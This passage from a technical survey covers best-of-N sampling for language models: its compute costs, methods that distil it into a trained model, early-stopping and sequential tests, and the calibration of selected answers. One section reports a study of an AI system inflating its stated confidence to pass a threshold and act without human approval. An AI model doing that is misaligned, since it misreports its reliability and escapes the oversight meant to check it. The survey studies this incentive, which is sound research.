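By a common estimate, the training pass over a response takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so each response used in training takes about as much computation as generating four. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with 16 problems per step and four responses per problem, for a total of 64,000 responses, or $T = 256{,}000$. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight responses per problem, so 1,000 steps would use 1,024,000 responses, for a $T$ of about 4.1 million.

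| N that training matches | Queries to break even, smaller run | Queries to break even, larger run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256,000 | 4.1 million |
| 4 | 85,000 | 1.4 million |
| 16 | 17,000 | 273,000 |
| 64 | 4,100 | 65,000 |

A popular service would quickly reach any of these query counts, but a team with a few thousand questions to answer would do better to use selection. Including the compute for scoring favours training. If scoring a response takes as much compute as generating it, in both training and selection, the smaller run matches best-of-16 in total compute after about 10,000 queries instead of 17,000. Including failed runs and the search for good training settings favours selection. Nakano and colleagues note that best-of-N needs no such tuning.

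The result depends heavily on which N the trained model matches. In one run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. If every problem had a 26.1% success rate, best-of-2 with a perfect checker would reach 45%. Success rates vary between problems, so the matching N is probably somewhat higher than 2, but it may still be far below 16.

Selection also requires scoring the responses to every new query. If correct answers are known only for the training problems, best-of-N must use an imperfect reward model after deployment, while the trained model does not need one.

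## Can the best-of-N policy be had for fewer samples?

Best-of-N generates N responses to every query and discards all but one. Developers can reduce this computation by training a model whose single response follows the best-of-N distribution, or by generating less text during selection. Most of these methods change the implied policy, by amounts that range from slight to large.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

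The simplest way to train a copy of best-of-N is to draw N responses to each training prompt, keep the highest-scoring one, and fine-tune the model to make these winners more likely. Meta did this for Llama 2. The loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the winners, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Apart from a constant, this equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(N)}\|\pi_\theta)$, which *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) calls the forward KL divergence. This divergence is smallest when the model reproduces best-of-N exactly.

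In practice, this takes a lot of data. With N = 8, for example, only one draw in eight becomes a training example. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the reference policy. Amini, Vieira and colleagues couldn't get a good trade-off between reward and divergence this way either (*Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, 2024).

The backward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^{(N)})$, instead averages over the trained model's own responses. The direction matters when the model can't match the target exactly. Forward KL penalizes the model for missing responses that best-of-N returns, so the model spreads its probability widely. Backward KL penalizes it for producing responses that best-of-N rarely returns, so the model avoids weak responses but may also drop some acceptable ones.

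An extreme case shows the difference between the two divergences. Suppose a model can only learn to be a filter, and the target is best-of-4. Best-of-4 occasionally returns very poor responses, so the forward divergence is infinite for any filter that rejects something, and minimizing it gives the unfiltered reference policy. The backward divergence is smallest, at 0.22 nats, for a filter that keeps the top 45% of responses. Its win rate is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for best-of-4 and 0.50 for the reference policy.

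### BoNBoN: learning from the worst response too

Gui and colleagues get more out of each batch by also using its lowest-scoring response. Best-of-N has density ratio $Nu^{N-1}$, so it raises the log probability of the best response, relative to the worst, by $(N-1)(\log u_{\text{best}}-\log u_{\text{worst}})$. The two logarithms average $-1/N$ and $-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N)$, which gives an average increase of

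$$(N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac1k.$$

For N = 8 this is 18.15 nats. The contrastive part of the BoNBoN loss is the squared difference between this number and the increase that the trained model gives each best-worst pair.

The contrastive loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities, so a model trained on it alone can make both responses less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the forward KL loss on the winners, which keeps their probability high. The weights are 0.005 for the forward KL loss and 0.995 for the contrastive loss, which makes their contributions about equal.

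Gui and colleagues describe best-of-N as the minimizer of both losses, but it minimizes only the winners' loss. The contrastive loss sets the same target increase for every pair, while best-of-N produces that increase only on average. For N = 2, the exact minimizer of the contrastive loss has a density proportional to $e^{2u}$. This is a tilted policy of the kind that is optimal for win rate. It returns the very worst responses 31% as often as the reference policy does, while best-of-2 almost never returns them. The win rates are close, at 0.657 for the tilted policy and 0.667 for best-of-2.

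The experiments used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on dialogue and Reddit summaries, with eight responses per prompt. In the dialogue task, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85%, compared with the 89% that the formula gives for best-of-8. DPO and IPO, two common methods that train on preference pairs, could match BoNBoN's win rate only with much larger side effects, such as nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these changes in length well. The same reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so the experiments show how well BoNBoN imitates selection but not how it performs when the score is faulty.

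### Variational best-of-N: the backward direction

Amini and colleagues minimize the backward divergence. When scores are continuous, it can be written as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^{(N)}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log u] - \log N.$$

Minimizing this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the log quantile and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. At N = 100, a median response loses 69 nats relative to the best possible response, while one at the 99th percentile loses only 1 nat, so the model learns mainly to avoid poor responses.

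N is now a coefficient in the loss, so raising it requires no extra samples. The method does need the quantile of each training response, which Amini and colleagues estimate by comparing its score with those of about 200 reference responses to the same prompt. They compute the estimates before training starts, and in one test even 32 samples per prompt, which took ten minutes on a single GPU, gave competitive results. The estimates are coarse near the top, though. With 200 samples, no estimate can fall between 0.995 and 1, and 39% of best-of-100's responses lie in that range. The resulting error is modest because the target's log density varies by only half a nat within the range.

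In the first experiment, a small GPT-2 model had to write positive film reviews. Amini and colleagues trained it with several methods at several strengths. They then pooled the results to find the trained models that no other beat on both quality and divergence.

| Method | Share of the frontier, win rate against KL | Share of the frontier, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
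| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares depend partly on how many settings each method had. Best-of-N did better than all four. BoNBoN did worse here than in the experiments by Gui and colleagues, who used larger models and different tasks.

For Reddit summaries, Amini and colleagues set N to 100, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and evaluated it with a larger reward model not used in training. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and was about equal to it at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-100 itself had the highest win rate at every temperature. On one example post, the larger reward model's scores were 3.08 for the starting model, 4.59 for PPO, 6.79 for variational best-of-N and 9.18 for best-of-100.

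### BOND: both directions, one doubling at a time

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimize the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. Each training step combines fine-tuning on winners with a policy-gradient update on the log quantile. They compared this mixture with each divergence alone on news summaries, using T5 models and targets of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. Equal weights lowered both divergences, while training on one alone left the other higher. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and more than the forward divergence alone.

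BOND also avoids choosing a large N in advance. Taking the best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is the same as best-of-4 from the original model, because squaring the distribution function $u^2$ gives $u^4$. Each round trains the model to match the best-of-2 version of an "anchor" policy, and the trained model becomes the next anchor. Ten exact rounds would give best-of-1,024, although no round needs more than two anchor responses per prompt. In practice the rounds aren't exact, and errors carry over from each round to the next. The effective N also keeps growing as long as training continues, so if the proxy is faulty, someone still has to stop training before N passes the point where true reward starts to fall.

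The practical version, J-BOND, draws one response from the model and two from the anchor. Two comparisons can't give a usable quantile, so it uses a crude reward of $-\log 16$ if the model's response scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. A response at quantile $u$ scores below both with probability $(1-u)^2$, so the expected reward for the median response is $-\tfrac14\log 16 = \log\tfrac12$, which equals its log quantile. The expected reward is −2.25 at the 10th percentile, where the log quantile is −2.30, and −2.72 at the 1st percentile, where the log quantile is −4.61. J-BOND therefore penalizes the worst responses less than the exact loss would. Its anchor moves 2% of the way towards the model's current weights at every step. This gave the same reward as updating the anchor suddenly every 50 steps, but with lower divergence.

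With Gemma models of 7 billion parameters, J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 54.2% on GSM8K and from 26.6% to 31.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains on MATH and BIG-Bench Hard were about one point. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each method. The Gemma experiments don't include best-of-N, so they don't show how far J-BOND falls short of it. J-BOND also beat variational best-of-N, but the version of variational best-of-N tested used J-BOND's crude reward instead of proper quantile estimates.

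### What a trained copy loses

The experiments that include real best-of-N show a gap in reward or win rate between it and its trained copies. A copy also lacks the guarantee that no response becomes more than N times as likely, even if its divergence from best-of-N is small. Best-of-16 returns the earlier one-in-a-million harmful response at most 16 times in a million. A copy with a backward divergence of 0.05 nats from best-of-16 could return it 0.9% of the time, and one with a forward divergence of 0.05 nats could return it 4.9% of the time. Neither loss would reliably reveal the problem, because training might never sample the response.

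The copy also depends on the reward model used to train it, so anyone who finds a fault in that reward model has to retrain the copy, whereas with best-of-N they can replace the reward model immediately. Selection still works on samples from the copy, though. With the same reward model, best-of-4 from a perfect copy of best-of-16 would be equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model.

### Training a model to be selected from

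Developers can also keep drawing N samples and train the model to get more out of them. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) motivates this by noting that a model given several attempts at a problem may do better to explore different strategies than to produce variations of its best single attempt.

For instance, suppose a steady model's responses are always at the reference policy's 80th percentile, while an erratic model's are at the 95th percentile half the time and the 45th otherwise. In single draws against the reference policy, the steady model wins 80% of the time and the erratic one 70%. If the reference policy and the model it faces both use best-of-4, the erratic model wins 77% of the time and the steady one only 41%, because the best of four reference responses is usually above the 80th percentile.

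Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that the right policy for any such procedure is still a tilted policy, but with a transformed reward. They first replace each score with its reward quantile, estimated from 100 reference responses per prompt, and then apply a function $\Phi(u)$ that depends on the selection procedure. Setting $\Phi(u) = u$ gives the policy with the best win rate for single draws, and $\Phi(u) = \log u$ gives the target of best-of-N training.

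Neither function suits a model that will be sampled with best-of-N after training. A response then affects the outcome only if it beats the model's other N − 1 draws and changes the comparison with the opponent's best of N. Near the reference policy, its value is proportional to $u^{2N-1}$, plus a constant. For N = 4 this is $u^7$, so improving a response from the median to the top adds 127 times as much value as improving one from the bottom to the median. The best function changes as training moves the model away from the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues solve for the function and the policy together and find that $e^{10u}$ is almost as good as the exact solution for best-of-4.

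Such a steep function magnifies errors in the quantiles. With 100 reference responses, their bound guarantees only that the estimates are within 0.14 of the truth with 95% probability, and an error of 0.14 would change $e^{10u}$ by a factor of about four. Near the 99th percentile, though, a typical error is only 0.01.

In tests with Google's PaLM 2, the method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, compared with the best of the alternatives, which included BoNBoN and BOND. A larger PaLM 2 reward model scored the responses, and its scores matched human preferences about 77% of the time. The method can also train a model to withstand an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful response. Training with $-e^{-10u}$, which mainly penalizes the worst responses, raised the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5% under this kind of attack.

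*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) trains models directly for the quality of the response that best-of-N selects. Picking the maximum isn't differentiable, so the paper develops imitation and reinforcement-learning methods that work around this. The trained models learned to mix their best responses with more varied ones.

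When answers are either right or wrong and the checker is perfect, the accuracy of best-of-N is pass@N, which has slope $N(1-p)^{N-1}$ in the success rate $p$. With 16 attempts, the slope is 13.8 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.0005 at $p = 0.5$. Training for the selected answer therefore concentrates on hard problems, which would help because ordinary training can lose rare solutions to them.

### Dropping weak candidates early

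Leaving some responses unfinished saves computation without any training. Speculative rejection starts many responses, scores the unfinished texts with the reward model, and drops the lowest-scoring ones. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) groups it with methods that rely on tuned thresholds and can't control the probability of a wrong decision.

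The implied policy depends on how well early scores predict final ones. Suppose we start 16 responses and drop half of them at the midpoint, which takes as much compute as 12 full responses. If the eventual winner always survives, the result is exactly best-of-16, with a win rate of 0.941. If the early scores are uninformative, the eight survivors are a random subset and the result is only best-of-8, with a win rate of 0.889, despite using the compute of 12. Between these extremes, the policy favours responses that look good early, and it may drop a proof that opens with an odd but useful lemma. The limit on the density ratio still holds, because the returned response is one of the original 16 draws.

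### Selecting block by block

Blockwise best-of-N divides the response into blocks, draws N versions of the next block, keeps the best one, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that its divergence from the reference policy is at most $(\log N - (N-1)/N)$ times the expected number of blocks. Best-of-N on whole responses is the special case where a single block holds the entire response.

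Blockwise selection reaches large divergences with much less generated text. Choosing among four versions of each of five blocks gives a bound of $5 \times 0.636 = 3.18$ nats, almost the same as the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, but generates only as much text as four full responses, a sixteenth of what best-of-64 needs. The reward can be similar too. In the idealized case where the total score is a sum of five independent normal block scores and has standard deviation 1, blockwise selection gains 2.30 and best-of-64 gains 2.34.

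Blockwise selection implies a different policy, however. It can make a response $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely, while the limit for best-of-64 is 64, so blockwise selection gives a much weaker guarantee against rare hidden damage. It also needs a score that works on unfinished text. If the value of an early block depends on what comes later, choosing the highest-scoring block can lead to a worse response.

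### When to stop drawing

Another way to save samples is to draw fewer responses for prompts where more would hardly help. If the choice of N depends only on the prompt, the policy for each prompt is still exactly best-of-N. If N depends on the scores of the responses already drawn, the implied policy can change.

AdaBoN, as Singh and Chowdhury describe it, first draws a few responses and uses them to estimate the budget for the prompt. If it discarded these responses, the resulting policy would be a mixture of exact best-of-N policies with different values of N. Keeping them saves draws, but the same scores then influence both the budget and the final choice, so the policy is no longer exactly such a mixture.

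Optimal stopping, studied for this purpose by Kalayci and colleagues in 2025, ends the search when the expected gain from another draw is smaller than its cost. Suppose the value of a response is its quantile and each draw costs 0.02. If the best response so far is at quantile $m$, one more draw improves it on average by

$$\int_m^1 (u-m)\,du = \frac{(1-m)^2}{2}.$$

This exceeds 0.02 only if $m$ is below 0.8, so the rule is to stop at the first response in the top 20%. For the four draws in the running example, with quantiles 0.31, 0.87, 0.52 and 0.08, the rule stops after the second draw.

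In this case optimal stopping is exactly a filter. It takes five draws on average and has a win rate of 0.9, so its value is 0.80 after subtracting 0.02 per draw. The best fixed number of draws is six, which gives 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737. Best-of-9 would match the filter's win rate, but it always takes nine draws.

If another prompt has scores spread evenly over a range four times as wide, then by the same calculation it is worth waiting for a response in the top 10%, which takes ten draws on average. If the range is only 0.04, the first response is good enough.

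All this assumes the distribution of scores is known. A practical rule has to estimate it from the first few draws, and its cost setting depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. In Singh and Chowdhury's tests on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the optimal stopping rule with a cost of 0.05 stopped after exactly four draws on every problem with the ArmoRM reward model, but averaged 14.9 draws with another reward model.

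### Stopping when one answer has a majority

Singh and Chowdhury's own method, from November 2026, is for questions with short final answers. It groups responses by final answer and tests whether the model gives one answer more than half the time. Once the evidence for this is strong enough, it stops sampling and returns the highest-scoring response with that answer.

The test gives each answer an imaginary betting account with one unit when it first appears, and every later response is a bet on whether that answer will come up again. The odds are fair for an answer with a true share of one half, so bets on an answer with that share or less don't make money on average. If the permitted error rate is 10%, the first answer to appear has to reach 20 units to pass. An answer without a majority has at most a 1/20 probability of ever doing so. Later answers have higher targets, chosen so that the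 probabilities of error sum to at most 10%, no matter when the procedure stops or how many answers appear.

The reward model affects only the size of the bets. With Singh and Chowdhury's settings, the largest bet multiplies the account by 1.8 if the answer comes up again and by 0.2 if it doesn't. If every response gives the same answer, the account reaches $1.8^5 \approx 18.9$ after six responses and $1.8^6 \approx 34.0$ after seven, so the procedure stops at seven. One miss at the largest bet costs as much as nearly three hits gain. If $\theta$ is the true share of the answer, the number of responses needed is approximately

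$$\frac{\log 20}{\theta\log(2\theta)+(1-\theta)\log(2(1-\theta))},$$

which is about 8 for a share of 90% and about 150 for a share of 60%.

The sequential test implies a different policy from best-of-N, because it certifies that an answer is the model's majority answer, not that it is correct. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, best-of-16 with a perfect checker returns the correct answer 81% of the time, but the sequential test will usually certify the wrong one after about eight draws. The test suits problems on which the model's most common answer is usually right.

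If the method certifies no answer within the budget, it returns the best response from the group with the largest reward-weighted share of the draws. The table shows results on MATH500 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the ArmoRM reward model. The simpler sequential test uses Abraham Wald's classical method, but that method's error guarantee fails here because the leading answer can change. ConSol also uses Wald's method, but it compares the two most common answers and ignores the rewards.

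| Method | Accuracy, at most 24 draws | Average draws | Accuracy, at most 512 draws | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 71.0% | 24 | 69.8% | 512 |
| Reward-weighted vote, all draws | 74.2% | 24 | 77.8% | 512 |
| Optimal stopping | 68.6% | 4.0 | 68.6% | 4.0 |
| AdaBoN | 71.4% | 18.8 | 69.4% | 380.5 |
| ConSol | 75.4% | 8.0 | 74.8% | 12.3 |
| Simpler sequential test | 74.6% | 13.2 | 76.4% | 18.1 |
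| Betting test | 74.4% | 15.6 | 78.0% | 196.1 |

Most of the improvement over best-of-N comes from voting, since the reward-weighted vote without early stopping does about as well as the betting test. At a limit of 24 draws, ConSol was slightly more accurate than the betting test and used half as many draws, so the reward model added nothing there. A stronger reward model, Skywork V2, did help, raising the betting test's accuracy to 78.6% while ConSol's stayed the same.

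With a limit of 512 draws, the betting test certified an answer on 65% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. Only 83.7% of the answers certified by a rival method were correct, but it certified answers on 86% of the problems, which must have included harder ones. The simpler sequential test may be the better choice, because it came within two points of the betting test's accuracy with less than a tenth of the draws.

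### Measuring a policy before paying for it

Before choosing N, a developer will want to know how well best-of-N would do on the true reward, which is often expensive to measure. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, from October 2026, shows how to estimate that performance from one rated response per prompt. The method also needs at least N − 1 other responses to each prompt, but these need only proxy scores.

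The estimate is the sum of a prediction and a correction. A language model judge or another easy-to-run model predicts the true reward of the response that best-of-N would select, averaged over every group of N in the pool. The correction is the rated response's actual reward minus its predicted reward, weighted by the density ratio of best-of-N.

The ratio depends only on rank. If the rated response outscores 12 of 15 pool responses and N = 4, it beats all of three randomly chosen pool responses with probability $\binom{12}{3}/\binom{15}{3} \approx 0.484$, so the estimated ratio is four times that, or 1.93. If the response's predicted chance of being right was 60% and it was right, the correction is $1.93 \times (1 - 0.6) \approx 0.77$. A single correction is very noisy, but averaging over many prompts removes the predictor's bias, even if the predictor is poor.

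Large N is still difficult because few rated responses rank high enough to be informative. By the mean squared density ratio given earlier, 1,000 rated responses provide about as much information as 234 direct draws from best-of-8, but only about 8 from best-of-256. A good predictor partly compensates for this. In tests on GSM8K with three models and two reward models, weighting the ratings without a predictor gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as weighting them with one at N = 256. Using the predictions without correction gave biased estimates, even with a reward model that ranked responses well.

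The same estimates can be used to choose N, but the N with the highest estimate may rank first only by chance. A safer rule computes a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single draw, adjusted for the number of values compared, and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it keeps N = 1. With enough data, the probability that this rule does worse than a single draw is at most the chosen error rate. When a weak reward model was paired with a strong base model, best-of-256 often lowered accuracy, and the safer rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate. HedgeTune, described earlier, addresses the same problem but requires the true reward of every sampled response.

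## How well calibrated are the selected answers?

Calibration can mean three things for a selected answer. The first is whether the implied policy's probability of returning the answer matches the answer's chance of being right. The second is how well the answer's score predicts its quality. The third is whether any confidence stated in the text, such as "I'm 90% sure", is accurate. Selection can worsen any of the three while making the answers better.

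### How often the policy returns an answer

A model is calibrated in the first sense if the answers it gives with probability 60% are right 60% of the time. Suppose a calibrated model faces many questions with two possible answers, and on each it gives A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Best-of-4, with the model's own probability as the score, returns A unless all four draws are B, which means it returns A 97% of the time. But A is still right only 60% of the time.

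| Procedure | How often it returns A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 60% | 52% |
| Majority vote of 15 draws | 79% | 56% |
| Best-of-4, scored by the model's own probability | 97% | 59% |
| Best-of-4, scored by a correct verifier | 97% when A is right, 13% when B is right | 93% |

Selecting by the model's own probability or by majority improves accuracy a little, because it avoids some draws of the less likely answer. It can't raise accuracy above 60%, since it adds no information about which answer is right. The frequency with which the policy returns the more likely answer therefore badly overstates the chance that this answer is right. A correct verifier does add information. With one, the policy returns the right answer 97% or 87% of the time, depending on which answer is right. These frequencies slightly understate the confidence a verified answer deserves, because it is certain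 to be right.

The model's original 60% can still serve as a measure of confidence. For long responses, though, there are too many texts that end in A to add up their probabilities, so the usual substitute is A's share of the draws.

### Vote shares from the samples that chose the answer

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this share is biased if it comes from the same draws that picked the winner. An answer is more likely to win when it appears unusually often by chance. In the two-answer example with 15 draws, the winner's share averages 63%, but a new draw agrees with the winner only 56% of the time. For two equally likely answers, the bias is about $0.4/\sqrt n$ with $n$ draws, or 10 percentage points at 15 draws and 4 at 100. The bias is close to zero when one answer is much more likely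 than the others.

The remedy is to choose the answer using one set of samples and measure its share in a fresh set. The fresh samples did not influence the choice, so the answer's share among them is an unbiased estimate of the model's probability of giving that answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three sets of open-ended questions with five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They drew 50 answers per question and used a language model to group answers with the same meaning. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten confidence ranges and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. Separating selection from measurement lowered this error in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, from starting values between 18 and 69 points.

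Most of the error therefore came from wrong answers that the model often repeated, and fresh samples will repeat them too. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6's winning answers had an average share of 83.5% but were right only 48.2% of the time.

### The winner's curse

Scores have a similar problem. Suppose each response's score is its quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best-of-16 winner scores 2.50 above the average response, but its quality is only 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 is noise. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

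In this example, the overstatement grows with N, reaching 2.29 at N = 1,000, but noise always makes up half of the expected excess over the average. Halving each score's distance from the average would therefore fully correct the overstatement at every N. The correction is less simple for other kinds of noise, where the curve of true reward by score quantile may flatten or turn down.

A simple way to estimate the quality of a selected answer is to learn how scores relate to quality on single responses and apply the same relation. This works if every question is equally hard, but when difficulty varies, it can fail even if the verifier's scores are exactly calibrated.

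### Why a calibrated verifier becomes overconfident

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, the verifier scores half the responses 0.95 and half 0.80, and 95% of the responses in each group are right. On hard questions, it scores half the responses 0.80, of which 65% are right, and half 0.40, of which 40% are right. Among single responses scored 0.80, 80% are right. The other two scores also match the share of responses that are right, so the verifier is calibrated on single responses.

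With best-of-4, the winner on an easy question scores 0.80 only if all four candidates do, which happens 6% of the time. On a hard question, the winner scores 0.80 in 94% of cases. Nearly all winners with that score therefore answer hard questions, and only 67% of these winners are correct. Selection raises overall accuracy from 74% to 79%, but it raises the average score of the returned response from 74% to 86%.

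Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *StartLux-Decision*, a company report on its own verifier models. They assume that candidates are independent given the question's difficulty, that easier questions tend to produce higher scores, and that a response with a given score is at least as likely to be right on an easier question. Under these assumptions, accuracy at a fixed winning score can't rise as N grows. Each extra draw must score below the winner, which is more likely on a hard question, so with more draws the same winning score is stronger evidence that the question is hard.

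The effect was large in their tests. Among responses that their 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 80% and 90%, 92% of single responses were correct, but only 78% of best-of-32 winners were. After ordinary calibration on single responses, the scores overstated the winners' accuracy in 111 of 113 combinations of generator and verifier at N = 16. The gap grew with N in all 126 runs examined.

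The error matters to anyone who accepts only answers above a certain score. Zhuang and colleagues set cutoffs that kept the error rate on single responses below 5%, then applied them to best-of-16 winners. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations. When they set the cutoffs using winners instead, the error rate was at most 5% in all 67.

Their correction for the scores also uses winners, predicting whether a winner is right from its own score, the average score of all the candidates, and N. The average helps because it reflects how hard the question is. Among single responses that the verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 75.6% when the other candidates scored low and 98.3% when they scored high. In best-of-N tests with five verifiers, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.8 to 14.6 points before the correction and by at most 1.2 points after it. The correction requires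 labelled answers, and when fitted to one set of questions, it overstated winners' accuracy by up to 6.1 points on new datasets.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a verifier that learns to judge candidates by reading them all together. On the answers each verifier chose, it was better calibrated than verifiers that score each answer separately. Its choices were also more often correct, with 58.7% accuracy on the AMC12 mathematics competition at N = 64, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative.

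### A calibrated score can still choose badly

A score can be well calibrated without being useful for selection. If every answer to a question gets a score equal to the model's average accuracy on that question, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers get the same score.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a simple predictor of correctness on a model's internal activations. The predictor was well calibrated, but choosing the answer it scored highest was only about as accurate as majority voting, and far less accurate than choosing with a perfect checker. The predictor was good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it ranked the right one higher only about 65% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 64% for a Ministral model.

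Scores are also biased upward when a model rates its own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's, largely regardless of whether it was right. Confidence in some wrong answers was near zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. If this bias raises every candidate's score equally, best-of-N still picks the same winner, but the winner's score is too high to use as a probability.

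### Reward models prefer confident wording

The third kind of calibration concerns the confidence stated in the returned text. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence rating to each. When the responses were identical except for the rating, the reward models consistently scored the one with a rating of 7 to 10 higher than the one with a rating of 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. One of the models was ArmoRM, which several of the selection experiments described earlier used to pick winners.

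Newer reward models have the same preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a recent benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

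Best-of-N can turn this preference into overconfidence without any training. Suppose a model is right 67% of the time whatever confidence it states, and that it claims to be 95% sure in a fifth of its responses and 60% sure in the rest. It is calibrated on average, because its average stated confidence is also 67%. If the ranking always favors the more confident response, best-of-4 returns a 95% claim 59% of the time. Average stated confidence rises to 81%, while accuracy stays at 67%.

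Correcting the reward model can reduce the problem for both selection and training. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activations between hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before computing the score. All five models became less biased against hedging. They then gave higher scores to direct wording on questions where they ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and to hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly.

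### When stated confidence earns approval

Some systems let a model act without human approval only if its reported confidence is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study the resulting incentive in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. If the model is penalized for the squared error of its reported confidence but gains from acting without approval, it does best to exaggerate whenever the gain exceeds the added penalty. For a task with a 50% chance of success and a confidence threshold of 70%, reporting 70% instead of 50% adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the expected penalty, so any gain above 0.04 is enough.

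They also prove a result for best-of-N on tasks whose true chance of success $p$ is below the approval threshold. It rests on three assumptions:

- No two responses get exactly the same score.
- The model sometimes reports a confidence above the threshold.
- Among responses above the threshold, one with a higher reported confidence never gets a lower score.

Under these assumptions, best-of-N has at least as large an average squared error $(c-p)^2$ as a single draw, where $c$ is the reported confidence and the average is over returned responses that pass the threshold. The error is strictly larger for N of 2 or more unless all passing responses report the same confidence. For example, if $p = 0.5$ and half the responses report 70% and half 90%, the average squared error is 0.10 for a single draw and 0.15 for best-of-4.

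The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to assuming that the score rewards confidence. A positive correlation between score and confidence error isn't enough, as Lovén and colleagues point out, because the highest-scoring responses might still report modest confidence. The theorem also covers only responses that pass the threshold, so it doesn't show that best-of-N makes confidence less accurate overall.

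Their experiment tests the effect of an approval bonus more than it tests ordinary best-of-N. For each of 100 tasks, they sampled up to 32 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The selector used the true answers to score each response, favoring a small squared error between confidence and correctness and adding a bonus for passing the threshold. It then picked the response with the best score. They measured confidence from the model's token probabilities because an earlier version, which asked the model to state its confidence, gave unusable results.

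Without the bonus, best-of-32 halved the average squared error, from about 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest bonus, the error was about 0.39, which is 41% higher than without the bonus but still lower than for a single draw. So selection can improve calibration a lot if the score rewards accurate confidence, but a competing reward can undo part of the improvement.

### What training does to confidence

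Training on human feedback can affect both a model's answer probabilities and the confidence it states. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as early evidence that models become overconfident after such training, possibly because it sharpens their output probabilities. In their experiments, they asked models to rate their confidence after each answer. Models trained on human feedback gave mostly high ratings, while the versions before this training used more of the scale. Across six sets of questions, PPO training generally made answers more accurate but stated confidence less accurate.

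A biased reward model doesn't always produce this result. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found biased against hedging. Stated confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels. When they added a length penalty, responses became shorter as intended, but stated confidence rose and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. They suggest that the penalty shifted optimization pressure from length to confident wording.

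Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a correction that works from one that only moves the bias elsewhere. They recommend applying best-of-N or training with the corrected reward, then measuring how length, confidence and flattery change in the output. Best-of-N is therefore a way to check for overconfidence before training a model, and it takes little compute.

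The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the tools a model uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it by reinforcement learning. The table gives each version's average stated confidence on questions that all three answered wrongly, so lower is better.

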